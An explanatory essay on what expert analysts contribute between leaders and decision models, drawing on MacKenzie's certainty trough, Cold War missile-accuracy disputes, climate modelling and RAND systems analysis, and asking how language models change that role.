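# When leaders query decision models without expert analysts in between

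## What did analysts do between a leader and a decision model?

A decision model is a formal or computer model that people run to inform a choice by someone in authority, such as whether to close schools in an epidemic, which bomber to buy, or how far to raise a tax. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British civil service's manual on the quality of analysis, describes a model as a tool for studying or understanding part of the real world. A model usually combines theory with assumptions to turn input data into numerical estimates. Every model leaves things out, and anyone who relies on one needs some idea of what they are.

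Leaders have mostly used decision models through expert intermediaries, people who run or interpret a model for a decision-maker and know something of its limits. In a large organisation, several people usually share this job. The Government Analysis Function divides it among an analyst, who designs and carries out the work a commissioner has requested, an assurer, who checks it, and an approver, who signs it off. One person may hold several of these roles on a small job, but the analyst and assurer must be different people.

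Disintermediation means removing the expert intermediary so that the decision-maker uses the model directly. The term comes from banking in the 1960s, when savers began buying securities themselves instead of leaving their money with a bank. Language models, AI systems trained on text that answer questions asked in ordinary language, have made it easy for leaders to bypass analysts in the same way. *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, published in The Cipher Brief, describes a scenario in which a commander or an ambassador asks a language model for an overview of the threat.

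Speed is a large part of the attraction of querying models without analysts. In *Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models*, Golden, Indelicato and colleagues (2026) had a language model run sixteen conventional models of oil, gas, shipping, water and the wider economy during the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz. They estimate that analysts working by hand would have needed a month to run that many models across five scenarios and refresh the results weekly. With the faster language models, one weekly refresh took less than ten minutes.

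The worry about removing analysts is over-trust, which means relying on a model more than its accuracy on the specific question warrants. US bank regulators warn in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people misapply it. A related failing is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own knowledge.

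Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. A forecaster who is 80% confident in each of ten statements, and right about eight, is well calibrated. Some researchers also apply the word to a system's users; *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* uses it for the fit between what people think a system can do and what it does. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, explain that this fit is hard to get right because people fall back on trust when a system is too complex for them to understand completely. A minister looking at the output of an epidemic model is usually in this position.

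### The intermediary's tasks

Suppose a health minister learns of 1,000 infections and asks whether the hospitals will cope. No epidemic model can take that question as input, so someone has to turn it into one that a model can answer, such as how many people will have caught the disease in 30 days if nothing slows it. Under British guidance, the analyst writes down the agreed question, its scope and how much uncertainty is acceptable for the decision, and the commissioner signs the document.

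Sometimes the analyst's main contribution is to change the question. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), a RAND Corporation guide for users of defence analysis, describes a case from the early 1950s. Congress had authorised about $3.5 billion for air bases, roughly half of it for bases overseas. RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, received a request for the cheapest way to acquire, build and maintain the overseas bases. The analyst spent months on the request before he assembled a team. He concluded that the Air Force should be asking where to base its strategic bombers, since the choice would affect the cost and destructive power of the whole force. The broader study contributed to a decision to keep the bombers in the United States and use foreign bases only for refuelling and restaging. An Air Force committee later estimated that this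 saved more than $1 billion in construction. It also made the bombers less vulnerable to attack. Quade and Boucher complain that, all too often, analysts instead accept the client's wording and start building a model.

The analyst next chooses a model and its inputs. Quade and Boucher argue that no model can serve for every question about an activity. They give the example of a street map, which is a good model of a town for someone walking across it but a poor one for an engineer trying to speed up the traffic. Choosing inputs also takes judgement. Early in an epidemic, the ministry may have no reliable local estimate of how fast cases double, so the analyst borrows one from another country, which adds uncertainty. The Government Analysis Function wants analysts to log each assumption, its likely effect, who made it and who approved it.

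Sensitivity analysis means rerunning the model with changed assumptions to see how much the answer changes. Fisher (1966), in *The Analytical Bases of Systems Analysis*, thought this was one of the major things an analyst could offer on long-range military decisions, where a true optimum was extremely difficult to find. But the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, still finds inadequate sensitivity analysis in government models. Its auditors add in *What makes a super model* that many of the models they examine don't test what happens when several inputs change at once.

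Some runs are wrong, and an intermediary has to catch them before they reach the leader. In Golden and colleagues' mildest scenario, for example, a short and contained closure of the strait, one model estimated a 15.7% loss of global GDP. The other models of that scenario gave figures ten to a hundred times smaller, and the same model had produced smaller losses in worse scenarios. The system flagged the figure, an analyst approved a fresh run, and the new estimate was 0.157%, exactly a hundredth of the original. An error of that size could have come from confusing a percentage with a fraction.

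Agreement between models can also mislead. In another scenario, four models showed the same 58.3% rise in the oil price, but only because the system had passed the price from one stage of the calculation to the next. Someone who knew how the models fitted together would count that as one piece of evidence, but a reader who saw only the output might count it as four.

The analyst then reports the result with its limits. The Government Analysis Function's manual requires this with the word "shall": analysts "shall" describe any limitations on the use of their work. Much of the rest of the manual only makes recommendations. Quade and Boucher also want the user to separate what a study shows from what the analyst would do about it, and they quote an Air Force general, Glenn Kent, who thought analysts should mostly leave recommendations out.

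Presenting an uncertain result takes skill, which Quade and Boucher illustrate with a borrowed story about a farmer. An analyst reports that corn is the best crop in a wet year, oats in a moderate one and wheat in a dry one. The farmer objects that he does not know what the weather will be. The analyst then draws up a table showing the yield of every crop in every kind of weather, including cane, which the first report left out. Cane is never the best choice but does fairly well in all weather, so a cautious farmer would plant it.

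Finally, someone has to answer for the work when a committee or an inquiry asks about it. Sir Nicholas Macpherson recommended in the UK government's *Review of quality assurance* (2013) that every model critical to a department's business have a single senior owner throughout its life. *Quality Assurance*, from the British energy department DESNZ, distinguishes responsibility, which lies with whoever carries out a task, from accountability, which lies with the person ultimately answerable for it. The commissioner is accountable for the whole programme. Analysts never took over the leader's accountability, but they could explain afterwards where a number came from.

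### A worked example

In the minister's example, infections start at 1,000. If they double every *d* days and nothing slows the spread, the total after 30 days is 1,000 × 2^(30/*d*). A doubling time of three days gives ten doublings and 1,024,000 infections, while five days gives six doublings and 64,000.

A minister who receives only the figure 64,000 learns roughly how big a problem to plan for, but cannot tell that the figure depends on a guess about speed. If the figure were 1,024,000 instead, the same minister might shut the country down on equally weak evidence.

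Now suppose an analyst reports that any doubling time from three to five days fits the data, and that the projected total varies sixteenfold across that range. The minister can do more with this than with either total alone. Averaging the two totals wouldn't help, because their midpoint is 544,000, while a doubling time of four days gives only about 181,000. In the faster epidemic, infections reach 64,000 on day 18, so hospitals prepared for the slower one would run out of room twelve days before the projection ends.

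The analyst can also say how to find out which epidemic it is. After six days the faster one would have produced 4,000 infections and the slower one about 2,300, a difference that should show up if testing keeps pace. But if the epidemic is the faster one, cases would double twice in those six days, and the minister would then be acting against four times as many. The minister has to decide whether to wait, and would not have known from one figure that there was a decision to make.

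An analyst should also point out, without being asked, that the formula sets no upper limit on the total. In a region of 800,000 people the higher total is impossible, so the analyst should discard the run and use a model that accounts for the shrinking number of people left to infect.

### What happens to the tasks when the leader asks directly

A current language model can do this arithmetic, and it can also write and run a much better epidemic model. The minister may well get both totals without asking. But an analyst had a duty to produce them, and without the analyst that duty lapses unless somebody else takes it on.

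Of the analyst's tasks, framing the question is the least settled. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling (2025)* lists dialogue with stakeholders about their goals and constraints as one way language models might help formulate a problem, but it also lists over-reliance and invented facts among the risks. *Intent Graph (2026)*, a paper on tools for exploring data, cites findings that language models cannot reliably handle ambiguity and that they write valid queries that answer the wrong question. The table shows where each task goes by default.

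| Task | Where it goes | In the epidemic example |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the worry into a question | To the leader | The minister's wording sets the question, unless the language model asks for more detail |
| Choosing the model and inputs | To the language model and its developer | The language model picks a doubling time, or gives a figure with no epidemic model behind it |
| Sensitivity analysis | Vanishes, unless the leader requests it or the language model offers it | The minister may see one total |
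| Rejecting implausible runs | Mostly to the leader | The minister has to notice that infections exceed the population |
| Reporting the limits | To the language model and its developer | The developer's training choices affect which warnings appear |
| Answering for it later | The analyst's part vanishes; the leader stays accountable | No one who did the work can explain it to an inquiry |

Official guidance is divided on who should fill these gaps. The Government Analysis Function usually classes AI as a "black box", a model whose inner workings nobody can easily see or explain, and concludes that subject experts must put more effort into checking its outputs. In April 2026, the American bank regulators left generative AI out of their model guidance because they considered it new and changing fast. They still expect banks to govern such tools under their own risk policies. The OCC, announcing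 the guidance to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026), said that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

Using a language model does not have to mean removing the analysts. In the Hormuz work, the language model ran the conventional models and wrote up their results, but analysts had to approve the scenarios, the numbers extracted from them and the final synthesis. Golden and colleagues built no unattended mode and left analysts to judge which assumptions were credible and which outputs deserved trust.

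### When an analyst is a check on over-trust

An analyst can restrain a leader only if the analyst knows the model's limits and reports them, and the leader gives them weight in the decision.

Each can fail while the others hold. The minister's analyst may believe that cases double every five days, having taken the figure from a colleague without checking it. This may be common if the sociologist Donald MacKenzie is right that committed users of a technology doubt it less than its makers do, a pattern he called the "certainty trough". Or the analyst may know that three days is just as likely but leave it out of the briefing because the minister's office asked for one number. Or the briefing may give the whole range, and the minister may pick the total that suits a decision already made.

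Bank regulators arrived at much the same conditions from their own experience. They say "effective challenge" to a model requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get something changed. Their earlier guidance listed "incentives, competence, and influence", as the law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Incentives and independence mainly affect reporting, since an analyst whose career depends on a programme has a reason not to mention weaknesses in the model that supports it. The British manual makes hearing a duty of the commissioner, who should understand the limits of an analysis and apply them.

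These are standards for how analysts and leaders ought to behave. The defence analysts of the 1960s and the expert advisers of later crises left enough evidence to examine, case by case, whether they knew the limits of their models, whether they told leaders about those limits, and whether anyone in authority listened.

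## Why might the people who build a model trust it less than those who use it?

MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of how engineers learned to guide nuclear missiles, plots people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the place where people produce knowledge about it. Uncertainty is high among those closest to that place, falls as distance increases, and then rises again. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, calls it an oversimplification to expect, as most people would, that those closest to a technology trust it most and those who know little about it fear it.

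The producers of the knowledge, at the near end, have plenty of doubts. An engineer who designs a missile's gyroscopes and studies where the test shots land is one example. Committed users come next and doubt least. They back the programme and rely on the knowledge but do not produce it, like an air force planner who assigns missiles to targets using the official accuracy figure. Uncertainty is high again at the far end, among people alienated from the institutions behind the technology or committed to a rival one. The trough is a dip in uncertainty, so certainty is highest at the bottom of it.

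Harry Collins, another sociologist of science, had already argued that research looks more certain to people further away from it. MacKenzie added that uncertainty rises again among those furthest away.

MacKenzie's evidence came from documents and from interviews with guidance engineers, defence officials and military officers. Grants listed in his University of Edinburgh CV date the research to between 1984 and 1989, so some of the engineers were recalling work from decades earlier. When he was interviewed about his own past in Schyfter and MacKenzie (2018), he remarked that an oral history interview can make you worry about the reliability of all historical evidence.

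He offered the trough as a sketch for others to test. In 1998 he wrote that several pieces of research "suggest" the pattern, and his figure shows it "schematically", with no data points and no units on either axis. His references for the chapter include work on climate change and on deaths caused by computer errors, so he thought the pattern might extend beyond missiles.

### The dispute over missile accuracy

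Cold War intercontinental missiles steered by sensing their own motion. Nothing could correct a warhead's course after the last rocket stage burned out. The US Air Force tested its missiles by firing them from California to Kwajalein, a lagoon in the Marshall Islands, and engineers adjusted the instruments after each shot until the warheads landed close enough to the target. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the pole, through gravity and weather that no test had covered.

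Richard Garwin, a physicist and former presidential science adviser, told The New York Review of Books in 1980 that whenever engineers changed the missile or the route, the centre of the pattern of hits moved away from the target by an amount nobody had calculated beforehand. Engineers could remove this offset, called bias, by trial and error on the test range, but they could not know how large it would be on a route they had never flown. An Air Force colonel replied for the Defense Department that variations in gravity and atmosphere were unimportant "if we have done our homework right".

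People with very different aims used the doubt about missile accuracy. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, distrusted missiles and favoured bombers, and made missile accuracy an issue in his campaign. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) quotes MacKenzie listing other uses. Opponents of the MX, a large new missile, gave the doubts as a reason to cancel it. Others cited the uncertainty to argue for radio guidance, or for bigger warheads, which do not need to land as close to their targets.

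The stakes were high because a small loss of accuracy makes a large difference to an attack on missile silos. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads fall. The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and it depends on the power of the warhead and the strength of the silo. The standard formula is:

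kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

If the lethal radius is 300 metres and the CEP is 150 metres, the ratio is 2, its square is 4, and the probability is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. With a CEP of 300 metres, the ratio is 1 and the probability is 50%.

The formula assumes that the warheads scatter around the target, so it leaves out bias. Suppose the CEP really is 150 metres, measured from the centre of the pattern, but that centre is 300 metres from the silo. If the scatter follows a circular bell curve, the chance of destroying the silo drops from 94% to about 41%. The table applies these figures to an attack on 1,000 silos.

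| Accuracy in war | Chance that one warhead destroys its silo | Silos left after one warhead each | Silos left after two warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEP 150 m, no bias | 94% | about 63 | about 4 |
| CEP 300 m, no bias | 50% | 500 | 250 |
| CEP 150 m, bias 300 m | 41% | about 587 | about 344 |

A country that expected its attack to leave four silos intact might consider striking first, but if 344 survived, it would face a devastating reply. The tests at Kwajalein could not show which row was right, because the missiles in the first and last rows might have performed identically there. The lethal radius was also uncertain, since nobody had tried to destroy a silo with a nuclear weapon.

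James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, made the same argument to a Senate subcommittee in a secret session in March 1974. Neither side could have high confidence in a first strike, he said, because neither could know how accurate its missiles would be in a real war. If accuracy slipped at all, "American counter-force capability goes to the dogs very quickly". (Counter-force means attacking the enemy's weapons instead of its cities.)

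Schlesinger doesn't fit the trough well. He ran the department that owned the missiles and was far from the laboratories that designed them, so the trough predicts that he would be among the most certain. The article also criticized opponents of counter-force plans for accepting the official accuracy figures as readily as supporters did, although the trough predicts that opponents would doubt them.

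### How doubts get lost

The simplest explanation for why builders trust a model less than its users do is that builders see the failed tests and judgement calls, which get left out as the results are passed on. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes the "insider uncertainty" of people directly involved in producing knowledge, even in settled fields. Designers of nuclear weapons stressed in interviews that their knowledge of a weapon's characteristics depended on human judgement. MacKenzie adds that they may have had their own reasons for saying so. For instance, a designer who wanted to keep testing bombs had an interest in arguing that calculation alone was not enough.

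One of these judgements is whether a test resembles real use. Spinardi (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing*, follows MacKenzie in arguing that confidence in an untried weapon depends on this judgement. Between October 1999 and July 2000 the United States tried three times to hit a dummy warhead in space with an interceptor, and succeeded once. The defenders knew in advance when the target would come and from where. The target carried a satellite positioning unit, a radar beacon or both, because no suitable radar could track the early part of its flight unaided. The decoys looked quite unlike the target to the interceptor's infrared sensor. The people who worked on the tests knew all this, while someone a few offices away might have heard only that the interceptor had hit.

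Sometimes the bad news doesn't reach the person in charge. Ernest Fitzgerald, a senior Air Force manager, described a January 1967 Pentagon meeting about the Minuteman II missile. The programme's director, Brigadier General Arthur Cruikshank, had taken over the previous summer, and his briefings had reported no problems. At the meeting, he admitted that about 40% of the new missiles were out of action. Further questions established that their guidance systems had failed.

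Claims about a model can also become stronger as they pass from its builders to its users. In the 1980s a British defence laboratory developed VIPER, a microprocessor for uses where a hidden design fault could be dangerous. Its developers set out to write a mathematical specification of how the chip should behave, and then to prove that the detailed design matched it. Such a proof would not show that the specification was right or that a factory had made the chip properly. *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip". Computer scientists in Cambridge and Texas later disputed that the developers had proved even this match. A businessman who had put much of his capital into the technology sued the Ministry of Defence.

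The people who build a system may know about a flaw while its users still trust it. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile hit a warehouse in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot defence system had failed to track it, apparently because of a tiny error in how the software represented time. Programmers had already found the error, and corrected software was on its way, but it arrived the next day. MacKenzie describes how the Patriots had reassured people in Dhahran, and he concludes from accidents involving computers that believing a system is safe can make it more dangerous, because people stop guarding against its failure.

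These cases all fit the explanation, but they are remembered because the confidence turned out to be misplaced. Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence, fits badly. The United States declared it operational in October 1975, and within months Congress voted to shut it down. Spinardi reports that, according to documents in the Nixon archives, hardly anyone in the government, the armed services or the contractor thought it would be effective. Many of these people were committed users in the ordinary sense. They went ahead with a system they privately doubted, so what backers say publicly about a programme is a poor guide to what they believe.

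### The challenge from climate modelling

Lahsen's *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) is the main challenge to the certainty trough. It concerns general circulation models, the computer simulations of the atmosphere and oceans that scientists use to project climate change. Lahsen spent time among climate modellers as a participant observer and interviewed them and the atmospheric scientists they deal with.

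Lahsen found it hard to separate the producers of a climate model from its users, because people build the model at several sites. Someone who writes the part that simulates clouds may take the part that simulates oceans from a colleague elsewhere, and so be a producer of one piece and a user of the rest. That person has no single position on a chart that shows distance from one place of production.

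Lahsen found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting the shortcomings of their own models. This is the more damaging finding for MacKenzie's scheme, which treats the producers of a technology as the people who know best how far to trust it. Lahsen's fieldwork suggests that building a simulation can also lead people to trust it too much. One possible reason is that a modeller may work on one simulation for years and stake a career on it, while a meteorologist who works with real measurements all day will notice sooner that the simulated clouds are wrong.

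Lahsen claims only that modellers sometimes over-trust their models, and the evidence comes from one field, so it does not show that most modellers do. Climate modellers may differ from missile guidance engineers because working closely with a model creates doubt mainly when the model fails often and visibly. An overconfident guidance engineer sees the next test shot land in the wrong place, while a climate modeller can compare a simulation with the past but has to wait decades to learn whether a projection was right.

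Members of a reading group raised another problem with the horizontal axis in a blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007). Distance from the laboratory cannot explain why Goldwater doubted missiles and an air force planner did not, since neither designed guidance systems. They differed in their politics and in which weapon they wanted. The axis therefore combines how much someone knows about the work with whose side they are on, and these need not go together. Garwin, for example, knew a great deal about missile guidance but criticized claims about its accuracy.

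### Uncertainty between scientists and policy-makers

Uncertainty can also change its meaning even when no one leaves it out. Shackley and Wynne (1996), in *Representing Uncertainty in Global Climate Change Science and Policy*, studied how scientists talk to policymakers about the uncertainty of climate simulations. The scientists had to discuss uncertainty but did not want to imply that it seriously undermined the authority of their science or its use in policy.

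Shackley and Wynne call the ways out of this bind "boundary-ordering devices", which are ways of talking about uncertainty that both sides can broadly accept while understanding them differently. Suppose a scientist tells a minister that further research will reduce the uncertainty. The scientist may mean that ten years of useful work remain, with no guarantee that the range will narrow. The minister may hear that the answer is nearly ready. Both are satisfied, but the minister now has more confidence in the simulation than the scientist does.

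This example suggests that doubts do not simply fall away with distance from the model. The scientist mentioned the uncertainty, and a transcript of the meeting would show that the minister heard about it. An analyst can therefore report a model's limits and still leave the leader trusting it too much. For the same reason, caveats in a briefing paper are weak evidence that the reader took the limits into account.

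A year earlier, *Integrating knowledges for climate change* (Shackley and Wynne, 1995) had applied the trough itself to the sometimes strained relations between climate modellers and the researchers who study the effects of climate change, with crop models as its example. A researcher who wants to know how harvests will change can feed a climate projection into a model of plant growth. That researcher uses the climate model and produces the crop model, and may be sceptical about the crop model while taking the climate model on trust. The result then goes to an agriculture ministry, where someone may take both models on trust.

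These objections make the trough hard to defend as a general law about producers and users. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that people who see a model fail have reasons for doubt that others lack, and that those reasons often get lost or softened as results are passed on. The people who see the failures are often producers, but a user who checks the model against measurements may see more of them. Some committed users also doubt a programme but don't say so.

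### Does it follow that leaders need analysts?

Under MacKenzie's trough, leaders are far from the model and inclined to trust it, while analysts are closer and have doubts. This suggests an argument against removing the analysts, which is that their doubts would go with them, but the argument needs several things that MacKenzie's evidence does not supply. He described who tends to be certain, and did not compare leaders who had analysts with leaders who had none.

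An analyst helps only if they have worked closely enough with the tests to know how uncertain the results are. If a president in 1980 asked how many silos a strike would destroy, an analyst who had worked on the test shots might answer that the chance per warhead is 94% if the missiles perform as they do at Kwajalein, but could be 41% if the northern route introduces a bias of 300 metres. An analyst who had only read the programme's briefings, a committed user, would confidently answer 94%. The president would be no better informed than if the programme office had sent the figure directly, and might be worse off, because two sources would now seem to agree on it.

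Many policy analysts also leave their doubts out of the work they publish. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) summarises the economist Charles Manski's complaint that economic policy analysts routinely give exact predictions and rarely express uncertainty, although the predictions often depend on unsupported assumptions and limited data. Manski calls this "incredible certitude". The practices he lists range from honest mistakes, such as extending a finding to circumstances where its assumptions no longer hold, to less innocent ones, such as choosing assumptions that yield a conclusion decided in advance.

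People who already believe in missiles are more likely to join missile programmes, and people who doubt them are more likely to back bombers. If that is why committed users are so certain, their distance from the tests has little to do with it, and showing them the failures might not change their minds. Researchers cannot easily separate the two explanations using interviews conducted years later. They would have to follow the same people as they moved closer to the tests or further away, or show the failures to some users and not to others.

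Leaders may not all start out too trusting. If Goldwater had won the presidency, he would have taken office sceptical of missiles. A good analyst might have raised his confidence in them, perhaps correctly. Without an analyst, a leader like that could trust a sound model too little, which is also a failure of calibration.

The example most favourable to the analyst is Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, whose job was to look for failures. He had access to the missile defence test results but had not built the system. In September 2000 he told Congress that the tests could not support a full decision to deploy, and would not have done so even if every one had succeeded. President Clinton deferred the decision that same month, saying that he lacked enough confidence in the technology. Spinardi describes the Clinton administration as unenthusiastic about missile defence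 to begin with, so the doubts may have given Clinton grounds for a choice he already preferred, which makes it hard to tell how much effect Coyle's warning had.

### Where language models fit

*Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019), a note for the Society for Social Studies of Science, suggests in part of one sentence that MacKenzie's account of military testing might also apply to AI. Placing the people around a language model on MacKenzie's curve is therefore an argument by analogy, and the analogy fits some of them better than others.

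The developers of the language model are the obvious producers. They see training runs go wrong and tests the model fails, so the trough would predict a good deal of doubt among them. But they know the model's general behavior better than its accuracy on a particular question. A developer may know how often it invents a reference without knowing whether its estimate of hospital capacity in one province is right. On that question the developer is just another user, and the people who counted the beds are closer to the answer. Developers also have a product to sell, and those who rely on the model in their own work are also committed users.

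Lahsen's objection about multiple sites of production applies even more strongly here. An answer to a minister may depend on text that strangers wrote years ago, on the developer's training, on instructions that another company added, and on documents retrieved that morning. Each contributor may know the weak points of one part. Quite possibly, nobody has seen enough of the whole to have a producer's doubts about it.

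Companies that build applications on someone else's language model are both builders and users. A firm that sells a briefing tool to a ministry sees the tool fail in its own trials, so it can be properly cautious about the part it wrote. But it usually cannot inspect how the underlying language model was trained, so it has to trust the developer's account and its own tests, which may not resemble what the ministry will ask. The firm is also competing for a contract, which gives it a reason to describe its trials favourably.

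Government staff who chose and promoted the tool fit the bottom of the trough best, because they rely on it and back the programme but did not help build it. Their colleagues may not fit there. An analyst who runs a conventional epidemic model and expects the new tool to replace it has the same motive for doubt as a supporter of bombers in 1964. An official who uses the tool only because a manager insists on it is neither committed to it nor alienated from it, and has no obvious place on the curve.

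The leader is the hardest to place in MacKenzie's scheme, which was about people with some stake in the technology. A leader who announced the programme and staked a reputation on it looks like a committed user, but one who opens a language model on a phone hasn't joined any programme. The curve also doesn't distinguish leaders who know epidemiology from those who don't, a difference that later experiments on expertise and trust in AI examine directly.

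Doubts about a missile's guidance system could reach a president only through people, but a language model can attach a warning to its own answer, or a developer can have the system flag answers about which the model is unsure. Such warnings help only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined errors that language models made on questions they could answer correctly in other circumstances. Depending on the test, between 10% and 40% of these errors came with certainty above a chosen threshold. The study measured certainty from the model's outputs, for instance by how much its answers varied in meaning when the question was repeated, and not from how confident the wording sounded. A system that flagged only answers below that threshold would have missed these errors. The models tested included Gemma and Llama versions available in early 2025, and current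 ones may do better, but the result shows that an error can reach the leader unflagged even when nobody along the way has removed a caveat.

Unlike missile planners, leaders who use a language model see the technology work on their own questions every day. A minister can catch its mistakes on a familiar subject, and may become more careful as a result. But if the model summarises reports and drafts speeches well for a year, the minister may also trust it on how a new virus will spread, where the minister can't check the answer in time. That means judging an untested use by tested ones, as the planners did when they relied on test shots to Kwajalein, though the missile engineers at least knew which route they had never flown.

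## Did defence systems analysts know the limits of their models and pass them on?

Systems analysis is the comparison of policy options by cost and effectiveness. RAND developed it for the US Air Force after the Second World War, and the Defense Department began using it in its own planning in 1961. Analysts wrote extensively about their methods, and some worked directly for a cabinet secretary, so we can tell fairly well what they knew and whom they told.

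Kahn and Mann, who both worked at RAND, contrasted systems analysis with wartime operations research in *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (1957). A wartime analyst had existing equipment and a clear objective, and had to work out, for example, how many ships to put in a convoy. A systems analyst helped to design forces for contingencies five to fifteen years away, sometimes without a definite objective. Kahn and Mann thought that almost any honest and technically competent person could have done useful work on convoys, but that in systems analysis "competent, honest people often don't do very well".

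Systems analysts also had less evidence to learn from. An analyst who changed the size of a wartime convoy could count the ships sunk the following month, but no one could check a study of nuclear bombers against the results of a real nuclear war.

### From a rejected bomber study to the Pentagon

In 1950 a RAND team under the mathematician Edwin Paxson finished a study of how best to bomb the Soviet Union. The team compared several hundred thousand combinations of aircraft and bombs, looking for the cheapest way to do a given amount of damage. The best option by this measure was a large fleet of cheap turboprop bombers, slower than the jets the Air Force wanted. The Air Force rejected the study. Airmen complained that Paxson had counted the cost of the aircraft but put no value on the crews' lives.

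Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, reports that some RAND economists, including Charles Hitch and Andrew Marshall, also saw logical faults in the way such studies chose between options. They called this "the criterion problem". For example, two fleets might do the same damage, but the slow one costs $4 billion and loses 600 crews, while the fast one costs $6 billion and loses 200. The slow fleet ranks first if only dollars count. But the fast fleet saves 400 crews for an extra $2 billion, or $5 million each, so anyone who picks the slow fleet is treating a crew as worth less than that. The model can't be used to determine whether this is right, and a general who sees only the ranking may not notice that this judgment is built into it.

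Hitch and another RAND economist, Roland McKean, concluded in 1960 that no all-purpose criterion exists. Their colleagues Alchian and Kessel (1954) were harsher, warning in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis* that systems analyses could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the conditions in which people used them changed.

RAND had more success with the air-base study described earlier, which began as a request for the cheapest overseas bases. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) considered how far the bases were from their targets, their supplies and the places from which an enemy could attack them, and how many bombers would probably be lost on the ground. According to *Defense Decisions* (1961), operations research had a "spotty record" in national defence, and large models had played only a subordinate part in its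 greatest successes.

Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in January 1961 and made Hitch the department's comptroller. Alain Enthoven, who had also been an economist at RAND, worked under Hitch and in 1965 became an assistant secretary in charge of a separate Office of Systems Analysis. The office's staff compared weapons by the job they did, whichever service owned them. They estimated each option's cost over several years and what it would achieve, then looked for the point beyond which spending more would add little.

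Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith described the work in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). Their best-known example concerned retaliation against the Soviet Union. They estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill 30% of the population and destroy 76% of industry, while 800 would kill 39% and destroy 77%. Doubling the number of warheads therefore raised deaths by nine percentage points and industrial damage by only one. McNamara used this kind of reasoning to resist requests for more missiles.

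The calculation was simple enough for a reader to check and dispute. It could show the point beyond which extra warheads did little extra damage, but not how much damage would deter a Soviet leader. McNamara judged that destroying a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would be enough, but no test supported that judgement.

### What the analysts wrote about their own mistakes

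Kahn and Mann's memorandum came out of a one-week RAND course meant to make Air Force audiences more critical consumers of systems analyses. They planned a book in which they would follow it with a chapter called "Ten Common Pitfalls", which they had already issued separately. They admitted that it began as a "diatribe" against common practices, and that they had softened it and removed the personal and classified examples. One target was "modelism", or becoming more interested in the model than in the world it was supposed to represent.

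They also distinguished an intuitive judgement from a "considered opinion", in which the analyst sets out the reasoning, usually in numbers. A considered opinion at its best makes fair allowance for uncertainty, but they wrote that at its worst it may be a long and misleading rationalisation of a position that someone had already taken. A reader can tell the difference only if charts and technical language do not hide the reasoning.

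In a passage from the memorandum reprinted on the blog Isegoria, Kahn and Mann compare the performance figures that went into the models to a porter's account of his tips. The porter tells a traveller that his average tip is two dollars and, when the traveller pays it, says this is the first time anyone has come up to his average. Kahn and Mann thought most estimates of average military performance were also "goals, often idealized and optimistic goals, rather than sober predictions".

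The joke's statistical point is that a range calculated from an assumed reliability doesn't allow for the assumption being wrong. Suppose a planner has 100 missiles and believes that each has an 80% chance of working. If the failures are independent, the number that work will average 80 and will usually fall between about 72 and 88. But if the 80% was the manufacturer's goal and the true figure in war is 50%, only about 50 will work. An analyst who gives a leader only the range of 72 to 88 has reported the uncertainty due to chance but omitted the larger uncertainty about the 80% figure.

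Edward Quade, who directed the RAND course, published such warnings repeatedly. RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) gave the question priority over the model and held that no inquiry could be complete. *Analysis for Military Decisions* (Quade, 1964) published lectures, meant mainly for decision-makers, on the uses, weaknesses and possible abuses of analysis. *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis* (Quade, 1966) separated difficulties that came from the problem itself, such as how to measure effectiveness, from those that came from the analyst, such as bias.

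By 1968 the list had grown. Quade's chapter on pitfalls in the guide he edited with Boucher has sixteen headings for common fallacies. Half of them bear directly on what a leader learns from a study:

| Quade's heading | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Overconcentration on the model | The analyst improves the model and neglects the question |
| Concentration on statistical uncertainty | The study allows for random variation but not for a wrong assumption or a surprising enemy |
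| Disregard of the limitations | Someone uses the result where its assumptions do not hold |
| Use of side issues as criteria | The study ranks the options by something other than the real aim |
| Adherence to cherished beliefs | The analyst or client protects an assumption from contrary evidence |
| Parochialism | Loyalty to an organisation narrows the options or tilts the comparison |
| Communication failure | The analyst and the decision-maker misunderstand each other |
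| Substitution of a model for the decisionmaker | A calculation settles something that a person in authority should decide |

In the same guide's chapter on uncertainty, Quade and Boucher included five remedies: buy time, buy information, buy flexibility as a hedge, run a sensitivity analysis, or argue *a fortiori*. In an *a fortiori* argument, the analyst makes every doubtful assumption favour the option they expect to reject. If that option still loses, the conclusion does not depend on the doubtful assumptions.

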